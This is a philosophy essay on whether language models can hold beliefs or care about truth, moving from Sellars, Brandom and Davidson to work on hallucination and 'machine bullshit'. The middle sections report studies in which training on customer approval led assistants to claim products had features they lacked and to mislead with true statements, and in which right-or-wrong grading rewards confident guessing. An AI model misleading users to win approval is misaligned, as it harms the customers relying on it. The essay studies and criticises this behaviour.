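The capacity doesn't require language or reflection. Flores thinks that bees probably have it, because they seem to update a mental map when another bee's dance tells them where to find pollen. Caterpillars don't have it. They climb towards the light, which normally leads them up a tree to food, but if someone puts a lamp at the bottom, they climb down and starve. A thermostat seems to lack the capacity too, since it responds to its reading but can't respond to evidence that the reading is wrong.

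On Flores's view, a state that no evidence could ever shift isn't a belief, even if it guides someone's actions and speech just as a belief does. She accepts this because she thinks people use the concept of belief partly to pick out attitudes they can change by offering evidence. Anyone who thinks the concept is mainly for predicting behaviour will see such a state as a counterexample to her view.

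### A standard of correctness

Ralph Wedgwood and Shah take "aim" as a metaphor for a norm:

A belief that p is correct if and only if p is true.

A norm can apply to people who break it, as the rules of chess apply to a player who moves a rook diagonally. So false and wishful beliefs don't count against this account, which is meant to explain what is wrong with them. Shah argues that the account also explains transparency. Someone who asks herself whether to believe that p is using the concept of belief. If she understands that concept, she knows that she should believe p only if it is true, so she looks into whether it is. Wishes can still influence beliefs that she forms without asking this question. Critics reply that recognising a norm doesn't usually move people so reliably, since many people agree that they ought to exercise and then don't.

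The truth norm distinguishes belief from supposition and imagining, but not from guessing, because a guess is also right if and only if it is true. A more demanding norm might do better. Timothy Williamson holds that one should believe something only if one knows it, and he calls mere belief a sort of "botched knowing". A lucky guess is as good as a guess can be. But if Anna concludes from a stopped clock that the last bus has gone, and by luck it has, something seems to be wrong with her belief even though it is true. Defenders of the truth norm can say that the fault lies in her other belief, that the clock is working.

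Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that the truth norm can't guide anyone. A driver can follow the rule "keep left" by seeing which side of the road she is on. To follow the rule "believe that p only if p is true", Anna would first have to form a view about whether p is true, and that view would already be her belief about p. Following the rule could then only mean continuing to believe what she already believes. Wedgwood and others reply that the norm guides people indirectly, through rules about evidence that they can follow, such as not trusting a clock that has stopped. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the rules about evidence guide people, while the truth norm is a standard for judging the beliefs they form.

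It is also surprisingly hard to say what the norm requires. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi consider several versions, including:

- You ought to believe that p if and only if p is true. This would require everyone to believe every truth, however trivial. Some truths can't even be believed without becoming false, such as "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining."
- If you ought to believe that p, then p is true. When p is false, it follows only that you have no duty to believe it. The rule doesn't forbid you to.

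Daniel Whiting suggests treating the norm as a permission: you may believe that p if and only if p is true. This forbids false beliefs without requiring anyone to believe trivial truths, such as how many grains of sand are on a beach. Others say the norm concerns what it is good to believe and imposes no duties.

A more radical criticism is that "correct" is just another word for "true" here. Calling a false belief incorrect would then only repeat that it is false, and wouldn't imply that anybody had broken a rule. Philosophers such as Dretske and Papineau hold that any norms on belief are practical ones and aren't part of the nature of belief. Anna's false belief that the last bus has gone is bad for her because she acts on it and pays for a taxi she doesn't need. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who hold this view often distinguish belief from other attitudes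 by its effects on action.

The usual reply is that other attitudes can have the same effects. A barrister who accepts for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent will act on it in court, but she might not lend him her car. Her acceptance affects only what she does at work, while a belief would also affect what she does elsewhere. So the critics may be able to distinguish belief from acceptance without a norm, provided that they look at enough of what a person does.

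### Hernandez Flowerman's argument

Whether belief involves a norm makes a difference to what can have beliefs. The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues that language models can't have them on some widely accepted views, and she sorts views of belief into three classes:

- Views that deny that there is a norm of belief in any sense.
- "Mere constitutivist" views, which allow that there may be a norm, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense.
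- Normativist views, which hold that there is a norm in some stronger sense.

She concludes that if either a mere constitutivist or a normativist view is correct, language models can't have beliefs, or intentions either. Her conclusion is conditional, so someone who denies that there is any norm of belief can accept her reasoning and still think that language models have beliefs. She traces the obstacle to how the models are structured. The argument can be reconstructed in four steps:

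1. A state is a belief only if the norm of truth applies to it.
2. The norm of truth applies to a system's states only if the system has a certain kind of structure.
3. Language models don't have that kind of structure.
4. Therefore, no state of a language model is a belief.

A trivial norm can still exclude things. It is a purely conceptual truth that bachelors are unmarried, and this excludes every married man. But the mere constitutivist version gives little help in deciding whether the norm applies. If being correct when true is simply part of what "belief" means, then the norm applies to a model's states if they are beliefs, so one would already need to know whether they are beliefs to use the norm as a test.

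A normativist's verdict depends mostly on what structure the second step requires. If a system has to be able to recognise the norm and hold itself to it, base models plausibly fail, but so do dogs and babies, which most people think have beliefs. Flores avoids this result by requiring much less. For her, beliefs are subject to a standard only in the sense that the capacity behind them has the function of responding rationally to evidence, and she thinks that richer norms, which make it appropriate to blame someone, don't apply to every believer. Some normativists also say that the norm describes how beliefs ought to be, as a clock ought to keep good time, without requiring the believer to be able to follow it.

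These weaker standards allow dogs to have beliefs, but they make the third step harder to defend, because one would have to show that nothing in a language model has the function of getting things right. It isn't clear which of Hernandez Flowerman's classes these standards belong in. In *The Unruly Mind*, Schnurr (2017) counts a view based on functions as a version of normativism, while Flores contrasts her own view with normativism.

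### Predicting what people would say

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan gives a reason to think that nothing in a base model could have the function of getting things right. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argues that the model is really predicting which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. It does the same when it completes a sentence about where the hobbit Frodo went after the ring was destroyed, or continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". To a reader, the first answer is about the real world, the second is about a fictional world, and the third is just the words of a rhyme. Shanahan says that these differences don't appear at the level of what the model does.

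He concludes that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Otherwise, knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" would be knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense. A model may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but nobody thinks an encyclopedia believes what is printed in it.

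Shanahan separates the bare model from the larger system built around it. He thinks it is a category mistake to say that a bare model has beliefs. He thinks the same claim about a simple chatbot makes sense but is false, because the chatbot can't check its words against the world and revise them. In the published version of *Talking about Large Language Models*, he adds that calling the chatbot's states beliefs would imply that it is answerable to external reality in a way that exchanging text with a user can't make it. He allows that talk of belief becomes more appropriate as a system gains tools, vision or a body. Many chatbots can now search the web and run programs, so his verdict on the simple chatbot doesn't automatically apply to them.

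Shanahan doesn't think post-training on human ratings changes much. On his account, the model then predicts which words people would be likely to write and raters would approve of. This describes training on preferences fairly well, but it fits less well when developers reward a model for getting a sum right, because the reward then depends on the answer being correct, whether or not anyone would approve of it.

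In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) object to Shanahan's claim that a model's internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about profit but still has beliefs about companies, because she needs them to make a profit. Similarly, keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text, as with the physics textbook.

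Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that we can't infer from what a process selects for that its products don't track the truth. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, yet humans track the truth, at least about some things.

This refutes the claim that a text predictor couldn't track the truth, but it doesn't show that any model does. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that tracking the truth isn't always useful, and that organisms sometimes do better with a fixed response than by learning about their surroundings. They therefore treat whether a model tracks the truth as a largely empirical question, and their own attempts to read beliefs from a model's activations were mostly unsuccessful. They also admit that they haven't fully answered the worry that a model's inner states aren't about the world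 at all, and so can't be true or false.

### Is tracking the truth enough?

A normativist can accept everything Levinstein and Herrmann say about means and goals and still deny that language models have beliefs. Their investor example shows that someone can have beliefs while pursuing a goal other than truth, but it assumes from the start that the investor has beliefs. If she makes a fortune because of a false belief about a company, she is still wrong about the company. The normativist wants an explanation of what would make a false state in a model wrong in the same way, even when it helps with prediction.

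A function acquired in training gives only weak support to the claim that a model's states are subject to the norm of truth. If most of the writers a model learned from thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a state that represented Sydney as the capital could count as a success in training. It would still be false, and the norm of truth is supposed to hold whether or not the truth is useful.

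The comparison with evolution makes this a problem for normativists too. Natural selection can also favour useful falsehoods, so if humans are subject to a norm of truth, it can't come from selection alone. It may come from what people do with their beliefs, such as asking whether they are true and criticising each other when they aren't. Leighton draws a similar distinction for the norms of language, between norm-sensitivity, the capacity to track norms and adapt to them, and norm-responsibility, the capacity to own one's commitments and be accountable for them. Leighton thinks that language models have a lot of norm-sensitivity but no norm-responsibility. If the norm of truth requires responsibility, Levinstein and Herrmann's reply doesn't meet that requirement, however well a model tracks the truth. If it requires only a capacity to revise states in response to evidence, as Flores thinks,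 a language model could satisfy it, and one would have to test how the model responds to evidence that it is wrong.

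## Indifference to truth and openness to correction

Tests of how a language model responds to evidence that it is wrong assume that such evidence could affect it. Some critics say that chatbots are indifferent to whether their statements are true, and that their output should be called bullshit, in a technical sense that comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

### Liars and bullshitters

In *On Bullshit* (1986), Frankfurt distinguishes bullshitting from lying. A liar has to pay attention to what she takes to be the truth because she wants to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. If a car dealer knows that a gearbox is failing and tells a customer that it is in good order, she is lying. A second dealer who has never looked at the gearbox, and says the same thing because customers like to hear it, is bullshitting, even if the gearbox turns out to be fine. Language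 Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's remark that the bullshitter's motive is "unconcerned with how the things about which he speaks truly are."

Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lies. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) explains that the liar still uses the truth as a reference point, while the bullshitter has abandoned it.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply this idea to ChatGPT. They call speech or text "soft" bullshit if its producer has no concern for whether it is true, and "hard" bullshit if the producer also tries to deceive the audience about what is going on. The second dealer's remark is hard bullshit if he poses as someone who has checked. Their argument is roughly this:

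1. Text that comes from a source with no concern for its truth is at least soft bullshit.
2. ChatGPT can't be concerned with truth, and its makers designed it to produce text that merely looks like a sincere claim.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit.

They also suggest, more controversially, that it may be hard bullshit. The argument applies to ChatGPT's true statements as well as its false ones, so if it is sound, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is bullshit when ChatGPT produces it, just as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would be.

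But the first premise also seems to apply to the talking thermometer. The thermometer has no concern for truth, so "It is 21 degrees" would be soft bullshit even if the device had been right every day for years, which is a strange thing to say about a good instrument. Hicks and colleagues could reply that the thermometer's builders were concerned with truth, and that this is enough. In that case, it should also count in a chatbot's favour if its developers reward it for correct answers. The charge then depends on how developers train a particular system, and the system's own inability to care isn't enough to support it.

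### Someone who could care

Indifference is usually a failing of someone who could have cared. A doctor can be indifferent to her patients because she is able to care about them, which her stethoscope isn't. The second dealer is open to criticism because he could have looked at the gearbox. If ChatGPT can't be concerned with truth, perhaps it can't be indifferent to truth either.

One response is to locate the indifference elsewhere. According to Liang and colleagues, Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu define the bullshit of language models by the intentions of their designers and deny that AI has beliefs in any meaningful sense. DeVilling locates the indifference in the reward that developers use in training, and calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". This avoids the objection, but it makes the charge a claim about rewards. DeVilling overstates that claim by saying that training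 on human preferences rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encode truth. People who rate answers notice some errors, and developers also reward models for solving problems whose solutions they can check.

The philosopher John Haugeland made a more general version of the objection in 1979, when he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In his later work, he argued that thinking about things requires a commitment to standards for what can and can't happen to them. If a rook seems to have moved diagonally, a chess player has to look again, protest, or accept that the game is no longer chess. Likewise, a physicist who gets a result that her theory rules out has to find a fault in the experiment or change the theory. If she didn't mind the conflict, it would be hard to say that she had a view about the physical world.

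Brian Cantwell Smith builds on this in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes reckoning, the calculation and pattern-matching that computers excel at, from judgment, which requires a commitment to the world. Someone who judges must recognise that her representation of a thing is different from the thing, and must revise the representation when it doesn't match. On this view, a program could find tumours on scans more accurately than any radiologist without judging that anyone has a tumour.

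Whether this is right depends on what "caring" means. If it means having a feeling, judging doesn't seem to require it, since people make judgments about things they feel nothing about. A bored accountant who adds up a column of figures believes the total, and would be mistaken if it were wrong. If judging did require feeling, whether machines judge would depend on whether they are conscious.

Caring about truth could also mean having a part whose function is to get things right. This definition is too broad, because the thermometer would then care about the temperature. It also undermines Hicks and colleagues' second premise, since training could give a chatbot's inner states such a function.

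Haugeland and Smith seem to mean that caring is a commitment, which is more than a function but needn't involve any particular feeling. The accountant shows her commitment if she finds the total is a penny out and rechecks the column, although she would rather go home. One problem is that this account may exclude dogs and babies, as the more demanding versions of the truth norm do. It also isn't obvious how to tell whether a machine has a commitment. We can at least check whether it gives up convenient falsehoods when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and that will depend partly on its training.

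### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong. The paper (three of its four authors worked at OpenAI) explains such errors without assuming that the model is indifferent to truth.

Some of the errors begin in pre-training, and would occur even if every sentence in the training text were true. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so a model has little evidence for one that appears only once in the text, or never. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which is based on the number of things that appear in it exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a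 base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A model that is 20 per cent confident in its best guess can then expect

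0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points

from guessing, and nothing from abstaining. Even a random birthday, with a chance of 1 in 365, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

If each wrong answer cost 3 points, the same guess would have an expected score of

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points

and the model would do better to abstain. In general, if errors cost t/(1 − t) points, answering pays only when the model's confidence is above t. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75 per cent. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues propose that the existing tests should use such penalties and state the threshold in their instructions.

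To do well on tests graded right or wrong, a model has to track the truth as closely as it can, because the best guess is the answer most likely to be true. Such grading therefore doesn't produce the indifference to truth that Frankfurt describes, though it also doesn't reward the model for telling the listener which answers are guesses. A model can reasonably guess at 20 per cent confidence, but it shouldn't present that guess in the same way as an answer it has excellent grounds for.

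Accurate confidence inside a model doesn't fix this. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70 per cent confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, so its confidence matches its record exactly. But if it states every answer flatly, a user who trusts it will be wrong 30 per cent of the time, with no warning of which answers are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues' calculation shows what a model that maximised its test score would do, but not how much of any real model's guessing is due to tests, since developers can train a model with one scoring rule and test it with another. The calculation does imply that changing the penalty for wrong answers could make a model much more careful about what it asserts. Haugeland would presumably say that such a model still didn't give a damn and was only responding to a different scoring rule.

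### Training for approval

Rewarding a model for pleasing people can weaken the link between its statements and the facts more directly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure this with what they call the Bullshit Index. For each statement, the index compares p, the probability that the model gives to the statement's being true, with whether the model claims that it is true. The formula is

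index = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average of p for the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The correlation r lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the last two false, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims the reverse, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, because a consistent liar's claims depend on her beliefs as closely as an honest person's do. If it claims that the first and last are true and the middle two false, r is 0 and the index is 1. The index therefore captures Frankfurt's distinction quite well, provided that p measures belief.

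To estimate p, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question and took the probability it assigned to the first token of the answer. This method follows earlier studies, but it uses one of the model's outputs as the estimate of its belief. Researchers have also tried to read beliefs from a model's activations.

Their main experiment used a simulated shop. A customer could see the prices of three products and wanted a certain feature. The assistant had further data about the products, which showed that the cheapest one had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left the matter open. Liang and colleagues compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The percentage of cases in which the assistant claimed that the product had the feature changed as follows:

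| The product, on the assistant's data | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| may or may not have it | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

The index rose from 0.379 to 0.665, though the chart with these values doesn't label the model. Another measure, which doesn't depend on any estimate of belief, is consistent with this change. The association between the assistant's data and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1.

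After training, the assistants behaved more like the second dealer than the first. When a product had a feature, they told customers so in nearly every case, whereas a systematic liar would have denied it. But they also told most of the other customers that the product had the feature. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the models less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

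The experiment shows that training on approval can have this effect when approval and truth conflict. It doesn't show that post-training generally does, because the shop scenario was designed to make them conflict. The two models were small even by the standards of 2025, so the figures aren't estimates for the assistants people use now. According to the project page for *Machine Bullshit*, the problem shrank drastically when the feedback came after a simulation of how the purchase would turn out. This suggests that the effect depends heavily on what the people giving feedback can know.

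Liang and colleagues also report index values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a different test. These high values are weak evidence of indifference because the test used only cases in which the assistant had bad news to disclose, such as that a fund was risky. An honest model would believe and say much the same thing every time, leaving little variation from which to measure a correlation. The correlations printed beside these values are also ten times too large to match them, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point.

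The paper's category of bullshit is also wider than Frankfurt's. It includes paltering, or misleading people with true statements, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its risks. Paltering became much more common in the shop after training, and it harmed customers' decisions more than any other type of bullshit in the study. But a person who palters has to keep track of the truth to avoid saying anything false, so she has more in common with the liar than with Frankfurt's bullshitter.

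### Inherited and live answerability

On Frankfurt's account, the trouble with a bullshitter is his attitude to the facts. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, thinks that a language model often needs "a route, not a better attitude," because the relevant facts have no way to affect what it produces.

Reynolds calls an output answerable to its subject to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. The system includes whatever is in use at the time, such as the model, its instructions, its tools and any human reviewers.

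A laboratory might produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" using a calibrated instrument. If the sample had contained 5 mg, the instrument would have given a different reading, and the calibration log or a test on a standard sample could have exposed any drift in the instrument. A model relying only on its training might produce the same sentence because similar figures are common in laboratory reports. It would then have written 3.2 even if the sample had contained 5 mg. The sentence means the same in both cases and may be true in both, but only the laboratory's version is strongly answerable to the sample.

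Running code gives a similar contrast. Suppose one model writes a function to sort a list, runs it on an empty list, and gets an error. It reads the error message and fixes the function. A second model can't run its code, but writes a function that works the first time. The second model did better this time, but if its function had also failed on empty lists, nothing would have led the model to fix it.

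A model without tools still has some connection to the facts, because people have corrected much of the text it learned from. If doctors found that a dose in a textbook was too high and later editions lowered it, a model trained on those editions can benefit from the correction. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. It depends on why people corrected the text. Propagandists may revise their work to make it more persuasive, and learning from those revisions doesn't make a model answerable to the facts.

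Live answerability requires that a new discrepancy between a system's output and the facts can still change the output. If doctors lower the dose again after training ends, a model with no access to new information will go on recommending the old one. Rewarding a model for correct sums doesn't make it answerable in this way either, because the checker corrects it only during training. Afterwards the model keeps the effects of those corrections, but nothing catches its mistakes on new sums.

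DeVilling describes an example from October 2024 in which a commercial model with no access to a clock gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 p.m. When the user pointed out that it had no real-time data, the model apologised and withdrew the answer. The withdrawal was reasonable, but the user's remark prompted it, and the model would have done the same if the time really had been 3:47.

A live route isn't enough for what Reynolds calls corrective control, the ability to detect and repair new errors. Five things have to be in place:

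- Information about the subject reaches the system.
- The system can register a discrepancy.
- The check doesn't simply repeat the original error. Asking a model the same question ten times and taking the most common answer may fail here.
- The discrepancy is specific enough to show what needs to change.
- The system can make the change in time.

Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a monitor that compares it with a separate standard and raises an alert when the thermometer drifts. If the people in charge ignore every alert, the first four conditions hold but the last doesn't.

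The account makes testable predictions. Access to medical guidelines should help a model with questions that the guidelines answer, but much less with questions that depend on measuring a particular patient. A measuring tool should do the opposite. Reynolds proposes this experiment but hasn't run it, so the account's value for predicting errors is still uncertain.

### A thermometer that checks itself

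Reynolds uses "answerable" in a causal sense, but for a normativist about belief, a state is answerable to truth if it counts as mistaken when it is false. A modest improvement to the thermometer suggests that a state can be answerable in the first sense without being answerable in the second.

Suppose a thermometer contains a sealed cell of ice and water, which stays at 0 degrees. The thermometer measures the cell every hour, and if it reads 0.8 degrees, it subtracts 0.8 from its later readings. It has corrective control over its own drift, because it detects an error using independent information from the cell, and the size of the error determines the correction it makes. It can even respond to a kind of evidence that its readings are wrong, which an ordinary thermostat can't. This makes it a better regulated instrument, but it seems no closer to believing anything about the temperature.

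A belief can also be mistaken when the facts no longer have any way to correct it. Someone may believe that it rained in Athens on the day Socrates was born. If it didn't, she is wrong, even if no trace of that day's weather survives. Reynolds can accept all this, because the account is meant to explain when systems get things right and doesn't require the system to be a thinker.

It is harder to say what the thermometer lacks. Suppose salt gets into the cell and lowers its temperature to −2 degrees. The thermometer, which had been accurate, now adds 2 degrees to every reading. The cell is its only standard of accuracy, so it cannot detect that the cell is at fault. A person with the same cell could notice that a second thermometer disagreed, or that butter stayed hard in a supposedly warm room, and begin to doubt the cell.

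Engineers could add a second cell, and then a third, but the device would still rely on some standard that it couldn't check. People also rely on unchecked standards, but it seems they could come to question any particular one, given the right evidence. If this openness is what makes a state answerable in the normative sense, then the thermometer fails because its corrections are so narrow, and an assistant with tools is a less clear case. It can compare a web page with a program's output and treat either one as the source of the error. How reliably a given assistant does this is an empirical matter, and Liang and colleagues' shop shows that a model can have the right information and still give the customer a different answer.

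Haugeland and Smith hold that even very broad correction would be only better regulation unless the system was committed to getting things right. But suppose that a system looked for errors nobody had asked about and withdrew every claim that depended on them, even when doing so lost it approval. Anyone who denied that it was committed to getting things right would have to say what was missing. If the answer is a feeling, the dispute is about consciousness after all. Another possible answer is that people who make a claim become responsible to others, who can ask them to defend it or take it back.

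## Giving and asking for reasons

The idea that a claim makes its speaker responsible to others owes much to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he argues that saying someone knows something places her in "the logical space of reasons", which means treating her as able to justify what she says. He contrasts this with describing her, as we do when we give her height or the state of her brain.

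### Knowing that one is reliable

Sellars considers the thermometer view, a simple account of knowing something by looking. On this view, the remark "This is green" expresses knowledge if the speaker has learned to say it when, and only when, she is looking at something green in standard conditions, such as daylight.

Sellars thinks this isn't enough. The remark must have authority, meaning that other people can infer from it that something green is there, and the speaker herself must recognise that authority. A thermometer's reading has authority in this sense, because people can infer the temperature from it, but the thermometer doesn't know that its readings are reliable. The speaker has to know that her saying "This is green" in good light is a reliable sign of something green.

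This requirement conflicts with a traditional empiricist view that people first learn particular facts by observation and then generalise from them. If Sellars is right, nobody can know any particular fact by observation without already knowing some general facts about which things are reliable signs of others.

The requirement also seems to lead to a regress. Suppose Jones knows his colour reports are reliable because he has noticed that the things he called green were green. Each of those observations would count as knowledge only if Jones already knew his reports were reliable. He would have needed earlier observations to know that, and as a baby he had no such knowledge.

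Sellars replies that Jones must be able to cite the earlier cases now, but needn't have known about them at the time. As a small child, Jones said "green" in front of green things out of mere habit. Now that he has the concepts he lacked then, he can remember those occasions as times when he was right. Similarly, a woman may remember a man with a black bag who came to her house when she was three, and know only now that he was a doctor.

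This stops the regress, but it leaves Jones's general knowledge and his particular observations supporting each other. Sellars accepts this, and thinks empirical knowledge is rational because people can question any part of it, though not all of it at once. A more serious difficulty is that his requirement seems too strong. A five-year-old can see that the grass is green, and surely knows that it is, without ever having considered whether her colour reports are reliable.

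### What the parrot lacks

Robert Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, says that an observer needs two separate abilities. The first is reliable differential response, the disposition to react one way when a condition holds and another way when it doesn't. Even a piece of iron has such a disposition, because it rusts in some surroundings and not in others. A trained parrot could squawk "That's red" in exactly the cases where a person would say it. The second is endorsement, which is taking a claim to be true in a way that commits the observer to its consequences and exposes the observer to challenge. Brandom thinks the parrot can't endorse a claim, because it doesn't treat "red" as implying "coloured" or excluding "green".

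A person can exercise one of the two abilities without the other. In an example from Sellars that Brandom discusses, John works in a tie shop that has just installed electric lights. Under these lights he often calls a tie green, then finds in daylight that it is blue. He is still inclined to call such ties green, but he learns to say "It looks green" instead. On Brandom's reading, John is withholding his endorsement of the claim that the tie is green, not reporting an inner appearance, so he won't have been wrong if the tie turns out to be blue. The parrot can't withhold endorsement in this way because it doesn't endorse claims at all.

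In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom explains endorsement by comparing conversation to a game in which players have a score. Suppose Ben looks at a paint sample and says "That's red", while Carla keeps track of what he is committed and entitled to.

- Carla records that Ben is committed to "That's red" and also to "That's coloured", whether or not he has thought of it. If he denied that the sample was coloured, she could tell him that he had contradicted himself.
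- She treats "That's green" as ruled out. Two claims are incompatible, in Brandom's sense, if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. If Ben adds "That's green", he is committed to both claims and entitled to neither until he takes one back.
- She may ask why he thinks it is red. "I can see it, and the light is good" would ordinarily show that he is entitled to say so. If she points out that the light bulb is red, he has to find another reason or withdraw the claim.

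The score records what Ben ought to accept, which may differ from what he does accept. So Brandom doesn't require anyone to believe everything that follows from her beliefs. A mathematician is committed to the consequences of her axioms even if she doesn't believe them all, and if someone proves one that she denies, she has to give something up. Brandom allows that a person might have an isolated belief from which nothing much follows, such as that cows look goofy, but he denies that all of someone's beliefs could be like that.

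It isn't clear how many of these connections a speaker has to master. Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, imagines a twenty-month-old boy who says "The house is on fire." His seven-year-old sister would know that the family should leave, and that smoke in the kitchen would be evidence of a fire. The boy knows none of this, so Brandom denies that he is claiming anything. Children presumably learn such connections a few at a time, and Brandom asks only for a rough practical mastery.

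But suppose a trainer taught the parrot to answer "coloured" when asked what follows from "red", and "green" when asked what "red" excludes. Two more trained responses wouldn't make the parrot a speaker. If thousands would, there is no sharp line between the parrot and a person, and they differ in how many connections they can handle and whether they can handle ones nobody taught them. If no number would be enough, Brandom has to say what else a child acquires.

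### Taking someone to know

Brandom also uses commitment and entitlement to explain what people do when they say that someone knows something. On his account, they attribute to that person a commitment to a claim, attribute entitlement to that commitment, and endorse the claim themselves. Suppose a visitor to a dark room seems to see a candle ten feet in front of him, but the owner of the house knows that a mirror is five feet in front of him and that no candle is behind it. She can attribute to him a commitment to the claim that a candle is there. She can also attribute entitlement, because he has good reason to think so. But she won't say that he knows it, because she doesn't endorse the claim herself.

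They correspond to belief, justification and truth in the traditional account. The main difference is that, on Brandom's account, someone who calls the visitor's belief true is endorsing the same claim rather than attributing a further property to the belief. The owner's opinion still doesn't settle whether the visitor knows. If her son has secretly taken away the mirror and put a candle at the far end of the room, she is wrong, and her son can truly say that the visitor knows there is a candle there.

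These three attitudes don't by themselves solve Gettier's problem. If a woman forms a belief about the temperature from a stuck thermometer that happens to be right, a neighbour who knows it is stuck can still attribute the belief to her, grant that she has good reason for it, and agree with it. Brandom suggests also asking whether the believer's reasons would be reasons for the person assessing her. The neighbour knows the thermometer is stuck, so its reading gives him no reason to believe anything about the temperature.

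Brandom calls Sellars's demand that observers know their own reliability "excessive". He thinks someone who reliably recognises candles in dark rooms can be entitled to say there is a candle even if she can't cite her reliability. But anyone who credits her with knowledge on this basis has to accept the inference from "She thinks there is a candle there" to "There probably is one." The five-year-old can therefore know that the grass is green if she understands the claim and somebody else can vouch for her eyesight. People can vouch for a thermometer too, but Brandom doesn't count it as a knower, because it doesn't understand any claims and so has no beliefs.

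One difficulty for this view is that a dog that buried a bone under a tree and later digs there seems to believe that the bone is there. Brandom says that animals without language have only informational states that resemble beliefs, which he calls "beliefs*". He thinks that the corresponding kind of knowledge consists only in reliability. Part of this dispute is therefore about the word "belief", since both sides can agree on how the dog's states guide its digging. But the distinction also leaves open the possibility that a machine has beliefs* without having beliefs.

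### Davidson's argument from surprise

Donald Davidson, the philosopher whom Swampman duplicates, also denied that animals without language have beliefs. His reason was that a believer must have the concept of belief. The philosopher Adina Roskies, in *Davidson’s Master Argument*, reconstructs his reasoning like this:

1. Anything that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
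3. Anything that has the concept of belief has a language.
4. Therefore, anything that has propositional attitudes has a language.

The first premise is that other attitudes depend on belief. Someone who hopes that her bus is late, for example, must have some beliefs about buses.

Davidson defends the second premise by appealing to surprise. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, and then finds the pocket empty. Davidson thinks that to be surprised, the man must notice that his belief was false. This means having a belief about a belief, so surprise requires the concept of belief. A creature that couldn't notice that its belief was false might stop searching the pocket, but it would have no idea it had been mistaken. Davidson holds that nobody can believe something without understanding that it might be false.

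Davidson defends the third premise by asking where the idea of a mistake comes from. When two people talk about an object, each responds to the object and to the other person's response. If their responses differ, they can see that a person's view of the object may not match the object itself. Davidson calls this triangulation, and he thinks a solitary creature could never get the idea of an objective truth that its own view might fail to match.

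Roskies replies that the argument fails on each of the most natural readings of "the concept of belief". On a demanding reading, having the concept means being able to attribute false beliefs to other people. Many psychologists think children acquire this ability at about four. But children of two or three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and almost everyone accepts that they have beliefs, so the second premise would be false. Other psychologists think infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, in which case the third premise is false.

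Roskies thinks Davidson had something weaker in mind, that having the concept of belief only requires understanding that things can differ from how one takes them to be. On this reading, she argues, infants have the concept too. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched someone put a toy behind a screen and then add another. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations. If looking longer shows surprise, and surprise shows that a creature has the concept of belief, then creatures without language can have that concept.

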